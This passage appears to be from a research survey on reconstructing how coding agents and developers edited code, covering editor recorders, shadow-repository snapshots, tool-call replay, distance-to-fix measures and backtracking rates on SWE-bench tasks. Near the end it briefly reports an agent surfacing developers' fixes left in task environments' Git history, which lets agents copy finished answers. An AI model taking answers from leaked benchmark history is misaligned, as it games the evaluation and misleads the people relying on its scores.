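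Models did worse when they had to supply a missing version. In the study's main test, they saw a completion and the developer's first edit to it, and had to predict the final code. On 15 problems written for this purpose, the best scores out of 1 were 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V3.2. In 71% of their errors, the largest models undid the developer's edit. They also changed an average of 3.5 lines that should have stayed the same. Smaller models trained on DECODE changed only 1.5 such lines, but in 26% of their errors they left the code as it was after the first edit. Training helped least with changes to functionality, the most common kind.

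Fifteen problems is a small sample, and predicting the end of a series is a different task from filling a gap in the middle. Still, a model asked to guess a lost version of a file will probably lean towards code it would have written itself.

### What snapshots establish, and how often to take them

Comparing two unaltered snapshots shows with certainty the net change between them, including changes made by shell commands, but not who made it. Snapshots usually leave out files that nobody added to Git or that the project tells Git to ignore.

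How much changed, on the other hand, depends on how often somebody took a snapshot. Let d(X, Y) be the number of lines in the shortest diff between two states. For any snapshot Sⱼ taken between the base state S₀ and the final state S_T,

d(S₀, S_T) ≤ d(S₀, Sⱼ) + d(Sⱼ, S_T).

An extra snapshot can therefore raise the total number of changed lines but never lower it. In the 2012 example with the factor, the line `int base = 5;` became `int unit = 5;`, then `float unit = 4.9;`, then `float unit = 4.89;`. A diff between the first and last versions has two changed lines, one deleted and one added. With a snapshot after every step, the three diffs have six changed lines in total. Two studies of how much agents rewrite their code are comparable only if they used the same snapshot frequency.

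Fairly coarse snapshot intervals may be enough for changes made by people. *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes* (2015) records changes each time the programmer saves a file, and cites earlier studies that found this reliable. But people work in bursts. Of the changes Negara and colleagues saw to one method within an hour, 85% fell within 15 minutes, so an hourly snapshot would have merged most of them.

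Agents need much shorter intervals. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code turn, in which the agent works on one user prompt, lasted about 20 seconds. Liang and colleagues dropped any snapshot taken within ten seconds of the previous one, which is a sensible way to remove near-duplicates when a human is typing. That rule would leave at most three snapshots of a 20-second turn, however many edits the agent made. Some tools therefore commit far more often to a shadow repository, a hidden Git repository beside the project's own. Even at shorter intervals, timed snapshots can record a file halfway through a longer change. Taking snapshots before and after each tool call avoids this, provided no two calls run at the same time.

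## Recording the editor's continuous stream of events

A code editor processes every change to an open file as it happens, so a program running inside the editor can store each change as well as copies of the files. VS Code, the editor FlightRecorder works in, supports such programs as extensions. Whenever the text of an open file changes, an extension can see where it changed, how much text was removed and what replaced it. It can also detect when the user saves, creates or renames a file, copies something, or switches to another window.

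This stream of events doesn't show where an edit ends or who made it, and a reconstruction needs both. A person typing `return` causes six insertions, while an agent may replace a whole function in one event. The extension also receives much the same kind of event whether a developer pastes a function or a formatter or agent rewrites it. A recorder has to infer both facts, though it can sometimes work out who made an edit from files that the AI assistant leaves on disk, such as its log and saved conversations.

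### Guessing the author from the size of an insertion

CodeWatcher, the plugin from the CodeWhisperer study, works only from editor events, without access to the assistant. *CodeWatcher* (Basha, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) lists eight types of event: opening a file, leaving it, inserting text, deleting it, copying, pasting, and the editor window losing and regaining focus. Each event has a timestamp in milliseconds, and insertions and deletions also include the changed text and the full line around it.

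To pick out AI-generated code, CodeWatcher logs an insertion only if more than three characters arrive at once. People normally type one character at a time, so the logged insertions should be either suggestions that the developer accepted or text pasted from outside the editor. Deletions have no minimum length. The log therefore can't be used for replay. If a developer types `x = 1` and then deletes it, the log contains the deletion but not the insertion.

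The size of an insertion also doesn't reliably show whether an AI or the developer wrote it. An assistant that changes a timeout from `30` to `60` may insert only one or two characters, and CodeWatcher would log a deletion but no insertion. A developer may also paste a long passage of their own from another program. Code pasted from a web page shows up as a loss of focus followed by an insertion, without a paste event. Basha and colleagues treat this pattern as a hint that the code didn't come from an AI, but they call it error-prone. A developer who copies an answer from ChatGPT in a browser would leave the same pattern.

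CodeWatcher did very well at logging events. In 150 trials, two users performed planned actions, and the team compared the log with the editor's contents and with outside timings, such as those from screen recordings. The log of insertions and deletions was 100% accurate and complete, even during rapid editing with undo and redo. CodeWatcher did worst on changes of window focus, where 13% of the logged events were wrong.

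Identifying who wrote each line of the finished code was much harder. Basha and colleagues wrote a script that compares each line of the final file with the lines in the log and gives each pair a similarity score out of 100. A score of 95 or more means *AI-generated*, 80 to 94 means *AI-modified*, and anything lower means *user-written*. On easy tasks done by three developers, the script labelled 68% of the code AI-generated, 7% AI-modified and 25% user-written. Its accuracy was 77% and its completeness was 41.5%.

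Those last two figures can't both describe the AI-generated label. If 68% of the code had this label and 77% of that was correct, the script correctly labeled 52% of all the code as AI-generated. If that were only 41.5% of what the AI wrote, the AI would have written more code than the files contained. The figures are probably averages over several labels, or come from a different set of lines. Either way, three developers are too few to estimate an error rate.

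Some of the errors follow from the method. It compares text without regard to where or when it appeared, so a common line such as `return result` counts as AI-generated if any suggestion ever included it. If a developer edits a suggestion until the similarity falls below 80, the script labels the line user-written. The script labels only the final file, so it leaves out anything deleted earlier.

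### How many edits a recording contains

Storing every keystroke avoids the gaps in CodeWatcher's log but produces a lot of data. In *Editrail*, Zhang, Jhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people, mostly students, working on two 20-minute Python tasks with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside the editor. Half could use Copilot freely, and the other half were supposed to use it only when stuck.

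| Task | Fewest edits | Mean | Most edits | Lines of code at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student gradebook | 51 | 788 | 1,679 | 188 to 319 |
| Hospital appointments | 37 | 769 | 2,610 | 198 to 306 |

The 40 histories average about one edit every 1.5 seconds, and the busiest has more than two per second. The histories with the most edits don't necessarily contain the most code, because a single keystroke and an accepted function each count as one edit. Someone who lets Copilot write nearly everything can finish with a few dozen edits.

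Percentages of edits are misleading for the same reason. Across all 40 histories, 62.67% of edits were the participants' own, 14.91% were accepted Copilot completions, 7.25% were human changes to AI-generated code, and 1.31% were direct copies and pastes. Most of the rest were actions such as opening or saving a file. But a single paste can contain more code than hundreds of keystrokes, so the 1.31% is a poor measure of how much code the participants pasted.

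Editrail, which Zhang and colleagues built on such recordings, uses students' conversations with the AI to work out where code came from. One extension records edits and Copilot chats in VS Code, and another records ChatGPT conversations in the browser. Editrail then marks an edit as AI-derived if the student pasted it from an AI's answer, accepted it as a completion, or typed something very similar to what the AI had written. Only the typed code requires a guess, because the similarity may mean that the student copied the answer by hand or that there is only one sensible way to write that line.

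The team also recorded the participants' screens and used the videos to check the logs, but they report no error rate. To test whether people can use Editrail's recordings, they gave twelve people, most of whom taught or tutored programming, a quiz about how students had used AI. Accuracy averaged 0.79 out of 1 with Editrail's timeline and 0.31 with only the code and the chat history. Participants' ratings of their own understanding differed less, averaging 5.92 out of 7 with the timeline and 4.50 without it, and this difference wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that a chat log and the resulting code can leave readers overconfident about what happened in between. The quiz didn't test whether Editrail had labelled every edit correctly.

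These histories mostly record people typing. A coding agent usually writes longer passages at once, so it makes fewer edits for the same amount of code, but it can make several within a second or two.

### Grouping edits with a debounce window

A recorder that copies files after every change would soon accumulate near-identical versions. A debounce window prevents this. Each edit restarts a timer set to the length of the window, and the recorder stores a snapshot only when the timer runs out.

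FlightRecorder applies this to agents' edits. Unlike CodeWatcher, it doesn't have to guess which edits Copilot made, because it reads Copilot's own log. Dick and colleagues describe the process as follows:

1. The developer starts a recording for one project folder.
2. FlightRecorder monitors the log for two kinds of event, namely completions that the developer accepted and edits that the agent applied.
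3. For each event, it stores the type, the time and the affected files. For an agent's edit, it also keeps the identifier of the request, which a researcher can later use to find the prompt.
4. Once the agent has made no edits for the length of the window, FlightRecorder commits the current files to a Git repository that it maintains in the background.
5. On request, or when the recording stops, it adds the saved chat conversations and Copilot's raw log to the same repository.

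Suppose an agent makes five edits to one line, and the window is two seconds.

| Time | Edit | The line afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Adds the line | `retries = 3` |
| 0.4 s | Changes the number | `retries = 5` |
| 0.9 s | Renames the setting | `max_retries = 5` |
| 1.2 s | Changes the number | `max_retries = 4` |
| 6 s | Changes the number | `max_retries = 6` |

The first four edits form an edit burst. Each arrives before the timer runs out, so FlightRecorder takes the first snapshot at 3.2 seconds, two seconds after the fourth edit, and it contains `max_retries = 4`. The fifth edit leads to a second snapshot at 8 seconds. The other three versions of the line are lost because the agent overwrote them before FlightRecorder copied them.

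Comparing the first snapshot with the original file shows one added line, as if the agent had written `max_retries = 4` straight away. Only the fifth edit appears as it happened, so the snapshots recover one change in five, a completeness of 20%. From the four events stored for this file between 0 and 1.2 seconds, a researcher can work out that three versions are missing and when they existed, but not what they contained.

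For edits at times t₁ to tₙ and a window of W seconds, the number of snapshots is

N = 1 + (number of gaps tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ longer than W).

The gaps in the example are 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 4.8 seconds. A five-second window would leave a single snapshot, and a 0.2-second window would leave all five. FlightRecorder's users choose the window length.

A very short window might still miss versions. FlightRecorder detects an edit from the log, after Copilot has applied it, and then needs time to copy the files. If the next edit happens during that delay, the copy may already include it.

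The exported conversations may be a better way to recover the missing versions. According to He and colleagues, the conversation files that VS Code stores for Copilot include the exact text the assistant proposed to insert and the path of each file. Somebody with FlightRecorder's export could try to rebuild the four edits of the burst from the conversation and check the result against the first snapshot. Dick and colleagues don't attempt this.

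### What Copilot's log leaves out

FlightRecorder has no event for a developer's own typing. Its snapshots contain whole files, so whatever the developer wrote since the previous snapshot goes into the next one, together with the agent's edits. The viewer colours each character by the commit that introduced it, so a line that the developer typed a minute before an agent's edit can get the colour of that edit. Dick and colleagues plan to record human edits separately, which would remove this source of attribution errors.

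The log also doesn't show whether the developer kept an agent's edit. VS Code, not Copilot, handles accepting and rejecting these edits, and FlightRecorder has no access to that decision. It stores the edit as soon as Copilot applies it, before the developer can review it. If the code is missing from a later snapshot, the developer may have rejected it, but they may also have accepted it and deleted it later. By contrast, FlightRecorder records completions only when developers accept them, so declined suggestions don't appear in the snapshots.

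A recorder that depends on another program's log can also stop working when an update changes the log's format. During a pilot study, Dick and colleagues had to adapt FlightRecorder because different versions of Copilot wrote their logs differently. CodeWatcher doesn't have this problem because it uses only the editor's events.

### FlightRecorder's trial with 18 students

Dick and colleagues tested FlightRecorder with 18 computer science students, who had 60 minutes to write a small Python project with Copilot on their own machines. The first part had detailed instructions and the second was open-ended. Eight students worked alone and ten worked in pairs. Valid data from 16 students produced 11 timelines, six from individuals and five from pairs. The team excluded one student who had used Copilot's command-line version instead of the one built into VS Code, and another whose Git configuration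 failed partway through.

The timelines show that the pairs left nearly everything to the agent, writing almost no code by hand. Among the individuals, one also relied almost entirely on the agent, two alternated between the agent and completions, and two edited the code themselves without completions.

The sixth student's agent worked through the command line, which left a gap from minute 5 to minute 35. The student had chosen the weakest model available, which probably explains why the agent didn't follow Copilot's instructions on using tools. On a timeline of edits, such a gap looks the same as time the student spent reading or thinking. Dick and colleagues knew the agent was working during this gap, but someone with a large collection of recordings could easily count it as idle time.

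The snapshots also show how individual functions developed. One pair's agent first wrote the core of a function, and later edits added optional parameters. Dick and colleagues think the pair wrote the function for the guided part of the task and extended it for two features in the open-ended part, but they say confirming this would take a manual check.

The FlightRecorder paper concludes that the tool reliably captures meaningful data, but it doesn't check the logged edits against an independent record, such as a screen recording or a scripted session. The share of agent edits that FlightRecorder misses or assigns to the wrong request is therefore unknown. The trial does show that the tool can record most sessions from start to finish on students' own computers.

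### Matching an assistant's proposals to later edits

The conversation files can also be the main evidence of who made an edit. RECAP, the recording platform that He and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, stores the code and the conversations separately and links them afterwards.

Whenever somebody saves, creates, deletes or renames a file, RECAP commits the change to a shadow repository. It also captures unsaved text once typing has paused for five seconds, or at least every 30 seconds if typing continues.

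These rules would treat the five edits to `max_retries` differently than FlightRecorder does. If each edit came with a save, RECAP would commit every version, provided it could keep up. If the file stayed unsaved, the longest gap between edits, 4.8 seconds, would be just too short to trigger a snapshot, and all five edits would go into a single commit at 11 seconds. How much of a burst RECAP records therefore depends on how often the agent or the editor saves.

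RECAP collects the conversations from VS Code's storage. Each proposal in them contains the path of a file and the text that Copilot wanted to insert. To decide who made the changes in a shadow commit, it takes these steps:

1. It computes the diff of each file in the commit.
2. It looks for proposals that Copilot made in the five minutes before the commit.
3. It compares the proposed lines with the committed ones. The comparison is fuzzy, meaning that similar lines count as well as identical ones, because the stored proposal may be formatted differently from the code in the file.
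4. It gives each file a match score and classifies the edit as a full match, a partial match or unmatched. A partial match usually means that the developer changed the suggestion or that the formatting differs.
5. If an edit is unmatched, RECAP checks how much new text it contains and how quickly it appeared. It suspects an outside source, such as ChatGPT in a browser, if the amount exceeds a set size or the implied typing speed exceeds 100 words per minute. The remaining edits count as the developer's own.

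He et al. don't report the score thresholds that separate full, partial and failed matches, or the size limit in the last step. Readers can still inspect individual decisions in RECAP's viewer, where clicking the label on an edit shows the matching proposal, the prompt behind it, the match score and the time between the proposal and the commit.

The last step is the crudest. If RECAP measures speed from the previous commit, a developer who reads for a minute and then pastes 400 characters has an implied speed of 80 words per minute, at the usual five characters per word. That is below 100 words per minute, so RECAP counts the paste as the developer's own typing unless it exceeds the size limit. He and colleagues also mention the opposite error, in which RECAP flags a large block typed by hand as external.

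Matching by text and time can also credit the wrong party. If a developer rejects a suggestion and then types a similar line two minutes later, RECAP could attribute that line to Copilot. Conversely, when an agent writes to a file through the shell, there is no proposed insertion to match, so RECAP would probably credit the developer or an outside source, even if a shadow commit contains the result.

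### When several proposals fit the same edit

A five-minute window can include several prompts, and matching is hardest when they all concern the same lines. This happened to one student in RECAP's trial, who was stuck on an error for 11 minutes. The student kept pasting error messages into the chat, and each time Copilot's change to `views.py` caused another error, eventually leading back to the first.

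An earlier draft by He and colleagues includes the full transcript. Over seven prompts, Copilot edited `views.py` 16 times, with two or three edits in each response. The student sent the last four prompts within about three minutes, so a single window could cover all four responses. Most of the edits were to the few lines at the top of the same two functions. For example, one response added `@typed_endpoint`, and a later one replaced it with `@typed_endpoint_without_parameters`.

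The two lines are quite similar, so under fuzzy matching a commit containing either could fit more than one response. RECAP's published description doesn't cover how the platform chooses between them. Choosing the most recent proposal would often be right. But if the student had just used undo to restore an earlier version, the platform would correctly attribute the line to Copilot but link it to the wrong prompt. That hardly matters for a study of how much code an assistant writes, but a reconstruction of the sequence of edits would have the wrong order and attribute the edit to the wrong prompt.

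Bursts also make the match less precise. If two edits from one response end up in the same commit, RECAP compares their combined result with the proposals. If the second edit overwrote part of the first, the diff lacks the overwritten lines, so the first proposal matches only partially or not at all, even though Copilot applied it in full.

Direct links between proposals and edits would avoid these problems. FlightRecorder comes closer with its request identifiers, but it can't separate the edits within a burst. Some newer tools record the author while the agent is making the edit, so they don't need to match text afterwards.

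### RECAP in a university course

He and colleagues used RECAP in a course on software engineering for machine learning in spring 2026. In a two-week assignment, students added two features based on language models to Zulip, an open-source chat program for teams. RECAP recorded 41 students who used Copilot. It made 8,239 shadow commits across 406 work sessions, about 20 per session. A session ended after 30 minutes of inactivity. By comparison, FlightRecorder's trial covered one hour per group.

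The chat records were less complete than the code records. Only 29 of the 41 students produced chat data, with 2,034 prompts in total, a gap that He and colleagues attribute to students using AI outside Copilot's chat, such as ChatGPT in a browser. For the other 12 students, RECAP had no AI proposals to match against their edits, so it could only classify those edits as human or external, even if an AI had written much of the code.

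Even with complete chat data, knowing which tool wrote a line may not reveal where the idea came from. After hours of failed attempts, one student asked ChatGPT how to structure the program and pasted its answer into Copilot's chat. Copilot then edited several files to follow it. RECAP attributes those edits to Copilot. ChatGPT's role is visible in the conversation only because the student mentioned it in the prompt.

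He and colleagues also measured the share of edits that came from AI and found that it fell slightly over successive sessions (r = −0.222). The trend is weak, since session number accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and it depends on an attribution method whose accuracy nobody has measured. If students gradually switched from Copilot's chat to other tools, or if their agents made more changes through the shell, the measured share would fall even if AI still wrote just as much code. He and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration of the platform and describe its analyses as exploratory.

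Researchers should be able to test the attribution with existing tools. RECAP and FlightRecorder both run in VS Code and work with Copilot, so a researcher could record one session with both and count how often RECAP's text matching agrees with the edits in Copilot's log. This comparison would still miss shell writes and any edits that the log omits. To test those, the researcher would need a scripted session with a known list of changes, like the one Basha and colleagues used to test CodeWatcher's log.

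## Replaying an agent's logged edit calls

A tool-call log shows which structured edits the agent made, because each call contains a file path and the text to write. Recordings made inside the editor often leave it unclear which program wrote a line. Anyone with the log and the base state can repeat the edits in order and rebuild the files as they stood after each one.

Gupta and colleagues rebuild the files rather than match each line of the final patch to the first tool call that contains it. Matching takes less work, but they rejected it because it can only show progress. Once a line counts as written, it stays written, so an agent that writes a fix, deletes it and writes it again looks the same as one that wrote it once.

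### From tool calls to file states

Their replay works on copies of the files in memory and doesn't run the agent again:

1. Load the base version of the project's files.
2. Go through the log in order and pick out the calls that edited a file, leaving out those that the harness refused.
3. Translate each call into common operations, each made up of a file path, a type of operation and its text.
4. Apply the operations to the copies in memory.
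5. Compute the diff between the base files and the current copies, and store it with its position in the run.

The translation is necessary because Simple Strands Agent (SSA), the harness Gupta and colleagues built for the study, gives different models different editing tools.

| Tool | Models that use it | Operations the replay recognises |
|---|---|---|
| `str_replace_editor` | Claude, Qwen, Gemini | Replace a passage, create a file, insert lines, undo |
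| `file_edit` | Grok | The same |
| `file_write` | Grok | Write a whole file |
| `apply_patch` | GPT-OSS | Update, add or delete a file |
| Shell | GPT models and others | Patches and whole-file overwrites inside a command, Git reverts |

The edits in the last row are in heredocs, blocks of text that a shell command takes as its input. For example, a command that starts with `cat > parse.py <<EOF` overwrites `parse.py` with everything up to a closing `EOF`. The replay scans the command for heredocs and parses any patch inside them with the same parser it uses for `apply_patch` calls.

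A replay that included refused calls would add changes that never happened. SSA refuses an edit if the quoted passage occurs twice or covers only part of a line. Other harnesses may replace every occurrence when the model meant only one, so a replay has to copy the rules of the tool that made the edit. Even a correctly written call may have had no effect. In some runs of gpt-oss-120b, a fault in the serving software removed the arguments from the model's tool calls before they reached the project.

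SSA also returns a diff to the model after each successful edit. A replay could compare this diff with its own result at every structured edit, which would test the intermediate states as well as the final one.

### Quoted text that doesn't match exactly

Suppose a file contains these two lines:

```
        if s:
            return int(s)
```

An agent may ask to replace some lines in a file but quote them with four fewer spaces at the start of each line. SSA's editing tools tolerate such differences and make the edit. A replay that searches for the exact quoted text finds no match and skips the edit. Any later edit that quotes the new text also fails, because that text was never inserted.

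Gupta and colleagues' replay therefore first tries to match the quoted passage exactly. If that fails, it ignores blank lines and collapses whitespace in both the file and the passage, then looks for consecutive lines in the file that match the passage. It does the same for patches that fail to match exactly.

This is much stricter than accepting any similar text. It would still reject `return int(s.strip())` where the agent had quoted `return int(s)`, so a missing edit can cause a failure that somebody notices. But Python files often contain the same statement at two levels of indentation, and once the whitespace is collapsed, the replay might change the wrong one.

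The replacement text can also cause errors. If the real tool adjusted the text's indentation to fit the file, but the replay inserts the text exactly as it appears in the logged call, the rebuilt file will have the wrong indentation. This would hardly affect Gupta and colleagues' later measurements, which ignore whitespace at the ends of lines. In Python, however, indentation determines which block a line belongs to, so it needs to be right for anyone who wants to run the rebuilt file.

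### Undo calls, checkouts and stashes

Agents take back their own edits in several ways, and the replay handles three of them:

- For the editing tool's undo operation, it keeps a copy of the file from before each edit. An undo restores the latest copy and removes it from the pile, so two undos in a row go back two edits.
- For `git checkout` or `git restore` with a file name, it returns that file to its base version.
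- For `git reset --hard` or `git checkout .`, it returns every edited file to its base version.

Going back to the base version is a simplification. Without a commit specified, `git checkout` restores a file to the version the agent last staged with `git add`, or to the last commit if nothing newer is staged. The replay is wrong if the agent has staged or committed some of its work. It is also wrong if the harness left its own set-up edits uncommitted, as happened in the archived runs that Ding and colleagues replayed, because the checkout removes those edits too. `git reset --hard` leaves untracked files alone, so a new source file that the agent never added to Git would stay on disk, but a replay that reset every edited file would delete it.

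Stashing needs different treatment. The command `git stash` sets uncommitted changes aside and returns the files to the last commit, and `git stash pop` brings the changes back. Agents use these commands to run a test on the original code. Gupta and colleagues ignore both commands because the agent isn't abandoning its edits and the final files are almost always the same either way.

 

However, if a test failed between the stash and the pop, a replay that skips both commands pairs the failure with the edited code, even though the test ran on the original. The replay has to include both commands to show which code a test ran on.

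### Changes the replay doesn't execute

The replay misses changes made by `sed -i`, its Perl equivalent `perl -pi`, and any script that writes to a source file. In the six-change session, this affects steps 3 and 4. The letters again stand for versions of the files.

| Step | Action | `parse.py`, real | `parse.py`, replayed | `report.py`, real | `report.py`, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit tool | B | B | P | P |
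| 2 | Edit tool | C | C | P | P |
| 3 | `sed` | D | C | P | P |
| 4 | Formatter | D | C | Q | P |
| 5 | `git checkout` | A | A | Q | P |
| 6 | Edit tool | E | E | Q | P |

The replay recovers four of the six changes, so completeness is 67%, compared with 50% for the structured edits alone. Because the replay handles the checkout, the text quoted in step 6 now matches the file. But the checkout also erases the error from step 3, and the final version of `parse.py` doesn't show that a change is missing.

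The error in `report.py` remains to the end. When a run solved its task, Gupta and colleagues fill such gaps from the submitted patch. They assign each missing line to the last edit of that file that the replay could parse or, if there was none, to the last shell command that includes the file's name.

In the example, the rule attributes the lines to step 4 if the formatter's command names `report.py` and no later command does. If the agent then ran `git diff report.py` to look at the result, the rule attributes the lines to that command, even though it changed nothing. If the formatter ran on the whole folder and no command named the file, the rule doesn't attribute the lines to any step.

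Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a run repaired this way ends with the right changes because they were copied from the answer. They describe the number of affected runs as small but give no percentage. For these runs, passing a final-state check is no evidence that the replay was accurate. Goel and colleagues are stricter and drop any run whose replayed files don't match the submitted patch.

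The repair also can't recover temporary changes, since it uses only lines from the final patch. If an agent made a change with `sed` and later reversed it with another `sed` command, neither edit appears. And because the rule picks the last suitable step, it can place a change later than it happened.

### Measuring the distance to a working fix

With a diff for every step, one can ask how close the files were to a correct solution at each point. Gupta and colleagues turn a patch P into a set τ(P) of changed lines. Each element consists of a file path, a plus or minus sign, and the text of the line without surrounding whitespace. Blank lines don't count. If d(t) is the same kind of set for the replayed files after step t, the distance is

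D(t) = 1 − max |d(t) ∩ τ(P)| / |τ(P)|,

where the maximum is over all verified patches for the task. The fraction is the recall of a patch, the share of its changed lines that the files already contain. D starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the files contain every changed line of some verified patch.

One verified patch for the task django-11292 changes eight lines in three hunks. In Claude Opus 4.6's run, the first edit produced two of those lines, so D measured against this patch was 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The files contained four of the lines after the second edit (D = 0.5) and all eight after the third (D = 0). The recorded value after the first edit was 0.67, because another verified patch had only six changed lines and two out of six is a higher recall. All three edits came between 27% and 29% of the way through the run.

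The verified patches come mainly from the runs themselves. In the main experiment, 21 models tried each task five times, and every attempt that passed the tests contributed its final patch. These patches cover 474 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 562 of the 731 in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger changes. The remaining tasks have only the developer's fix, so an agent working on a different but valid solution may seem to make no progress.

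Gupta and colleagues also had to remove scratch files, such as scripts for reproducing the bug, which no other run could be expected to match. These files accounted for about 31% of the changed lines in the collected patches.

The measure ignores anything the agent adds beyond the verified patch, so that a harmless comment doesn't increase the distance. As a result, D = 0 doesn't prove that the code works, since another line in the same file may break it. A correct fix that is worded differently from the verified patch can also score close to 1. For solved runs, Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the run's own final patch as a verified patch, so D always ends at 0. If the fix is unusual, D then mostly measures how much of its own final patch the agent has written so far.

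Some models write full paths, such as `/testbed/django/db/models/query_utils.py`, while the verified patches use paths that start at `django/`. A program comparing them treats the same file as two different files, so nothing matches and D stays at 1 for the whole run. The replay therefore has to convert every path to start from the project's folder.

The other error is to compare the sets of lines in two versions instead of computing a diff. Suppose `return None` appears in two functions and the agent changes one of them to `return 0`. A diff shows one deleted line and one added line. A set comparison shows only the added line, because `return None` is still somewhere in the file. If the verified patch consists of this one change, recall comes out as 1/2 and D as 0.5, when D should be 0. In a test by Gupta and colleagues, this mistake raised the distance at the end of runs by about 0.2.

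### Fixes that agents wrote and then removed

In the Django run described at the start, Gemini 3 Flash was attempting the task django-14140 when it lost a correct fix. Its first edit, 15% of the way through the run, produced all 12 changed lines of the developer's own fix, so D fell to 0. Its second edit, at 46%, left only one of those lines matching, so D rose to 11/12, or about 0.92. D was still about 0.9 at the end.

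A run by Gemini 3.1 Pro on astropy-12907, a task from an astronomy library, begins in much the same way. The developer's fix changes one line so that a matrix receives the values in `right` instead of the number 1. The agent made this change 13% of the way through and would have passed the hidden tests if it had submitted then. Instead, it tried a more complicated case, and the result still looked wrong. At 27%, it ran `git checkout` on the file to see how the original code behaved, which undid the fix and moved D from 0 back to 1.

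While the fix was gone, the agent found a second bug in the same file, a call to `np.roll` that flattened a matrix before shifting it. It repaired the call at 61%. A patch with both fixes has four changed lines, and the files then contained two of them, so D was 0.5. The agent then put the first fix back, which returned D to 0, and the run passed.

D jumps upwards in both runs, although one agent had thrown away its solution and the other was running an experiment. Telling these cases apart requires reading the commands and messages around the edit. A replay also has to handle Git reverts. If the replay of the Astropy run skipped the checkout, the first fix would stay in the replayed file throughout, and D would never rise.

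Agents lose fixes in other harnesses too. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 914 failed runs of the SWE-agent harness on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong patch. In 97 of them (10.6%), an intermediate edit shared more than half its tokens with the developer's fix before a later edit overwrote or damaged it. That standard is loose, because a wrong condition in the right place could easily meet it. When they compared the hunks themselves, 30 of the 97 matched the fix exactly or nearly.

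In five of the 914 runs, or about 0.5%, an intermediate version contained the developer's exact patch. Kim and colleagues submitted those five versions to the benchmark's official tests, and all passed. Passing the tests is better evidence than D = 0 because it shows that the recovered versions worked. The count leaves out any correct version that was written differently from the developer's patch.

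### How often edits move away from a fix

The table gives the backtracking rate, the share of distance-changing edits that raised D, for solved runs by some of the models.

| Model | Backtracking, SWE-bench Verified | Tasks solved, SWE-bench Verified | Backtracking, SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9% | 78.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 80.8% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 9.6% | 77.6% | 5.9% |
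| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4% | 80.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 80.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2% | 59.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 0.9% | 76.8% | 0.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 solved the same share of SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5.4 came within one percentage point of both while backtracking far less. A model can also backtrack rarely and still perform poorly, as GPT-OSS 20B did. Gemini 3 Flash backtracked at least once in 36% of its runs, compared with 2% for GPT-5.2-codex.

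The rates fall sharply on larger tasks. On Deep-SWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that need still bigger changes, they range from 0.2% to 2.0%. This drop could occur even if agents hesitate just as much on those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a single edit often produces the whole patch, as it did in 70% of Opus 4.6's solved runs, so one revert raises the rate more than it does on larger tasks, where agents build the patch over many edits, usually one file at a time.

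How much more one model backtracks than another also depends on the measure. Gupta and colleagues also calculate how far each run's D is, at each moment, above the lowest value it has reached so far, and average this over runs. This measure gives more weight to large and lasting departures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average peaks about three times as high as Opus 4.6's, whereas by the share of edits it backtracks only one and a half times as much.

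The replay also shows when agents write their fixes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 solved almost the same share of Deep-SWE, but GPT-5.6 Sol's median solved run had covered half the distance 41% of the way through, compared with 69% for Grok 4.7. The rule for missing lines favours late steps, so it may make some runs appear to reach the halfway point later than they did.

The study's backtracking rates exclude failed runs, including the django-14140 run, so they don't measure how often models destroy a correct fix. They also exclude Terminal-Bench-2, a set of command-line tasks, because it has no reference patches to compare with. On SWE-bench Pro, the Git history in the public task environments still contained the developers' fixes. Opus 4.6 displayed the fix in 4.67% of tasks, and an agent that copies a finished fix has little reason to backtrack.

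Shell writes probably make the rates too low. The rule for missing lines can only add parts of the final patch, which lowers D or leaves it unchanged. An agent that undoes its work with `sed` therefore doesn't appear to backtrack.

As a check, Gupta and colleagues counted undo calls and Git reverts directly and divided the total by the number of edits. This gave 14.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.7% for Opus 4.6 and nearly zero for the GPT models, all very close to the replay's figures. Both methods use the same log and recognise the same kinds of revert, so we can't tell from their agreement how many reverts they both miss, although Gupta and colleagues describe the methods as independent.

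### Running the recorded commands again

Replaying edits in memory would miss much of the run for a harness like Mini-SWE-Agent, where every change goes through the shell. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead reran the recorded commands in order in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the task's environment, with each command's original time limit. After every step, they compared the output, return code, list of changed files and Git diff with those from the original run. Before comparing outputs, they applied 26 rules to mask values such as timestamps and memory addresses, which differ harmlessly from run to run.

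Shen and colleagues discarded a run at the first mismatch, and 70 of 94 runs (74%) passed. The others printed values that change each time. Some of those runs may still have produced the right files, so 74% may understate how often replay worked. Thupakula's result was much higher, at 403 out of 408, but it came from shorter runs that rarely changed a file.

An agent can also continue working from a state rebuilt in a container. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent from points along 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, and measured how often it still succeeded. They also asked four language models to read each run and mark the first mistake. Of the 95 different marked steps they tested, 64 showed no drop in the agent's chance of success. The runs came from a small group of tasks that the agent solved only some of the time, so the exact share may differ for other tasks. But the result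 suggests that reading a log is a poor way to find the edit that ruined a run, even for a strong model.

Both kinds of replay need the base state, which a log from somebody else's machine may not include. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a way to recover it. A recovery agent builds a first guess at the original files and environment, and the system replays the logged tool calls in it. Another agent scores how well each new result matches the recorded one. Low scores point to a missing file or a wrong version, which the recovery agent repairs before the next round.

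This check uses calls that only read files, which an edit replay ignores. *FullStack-Agent* (2026) also reruns such calls, but it replaces the recorded outputs with the new ones, so the recorded outputs can't serve as a check. In *Trace2Eval*, a perfect score means that the replay reproduced every recorded result, but files that the agent never read, searched or ran could still differ from the originals.

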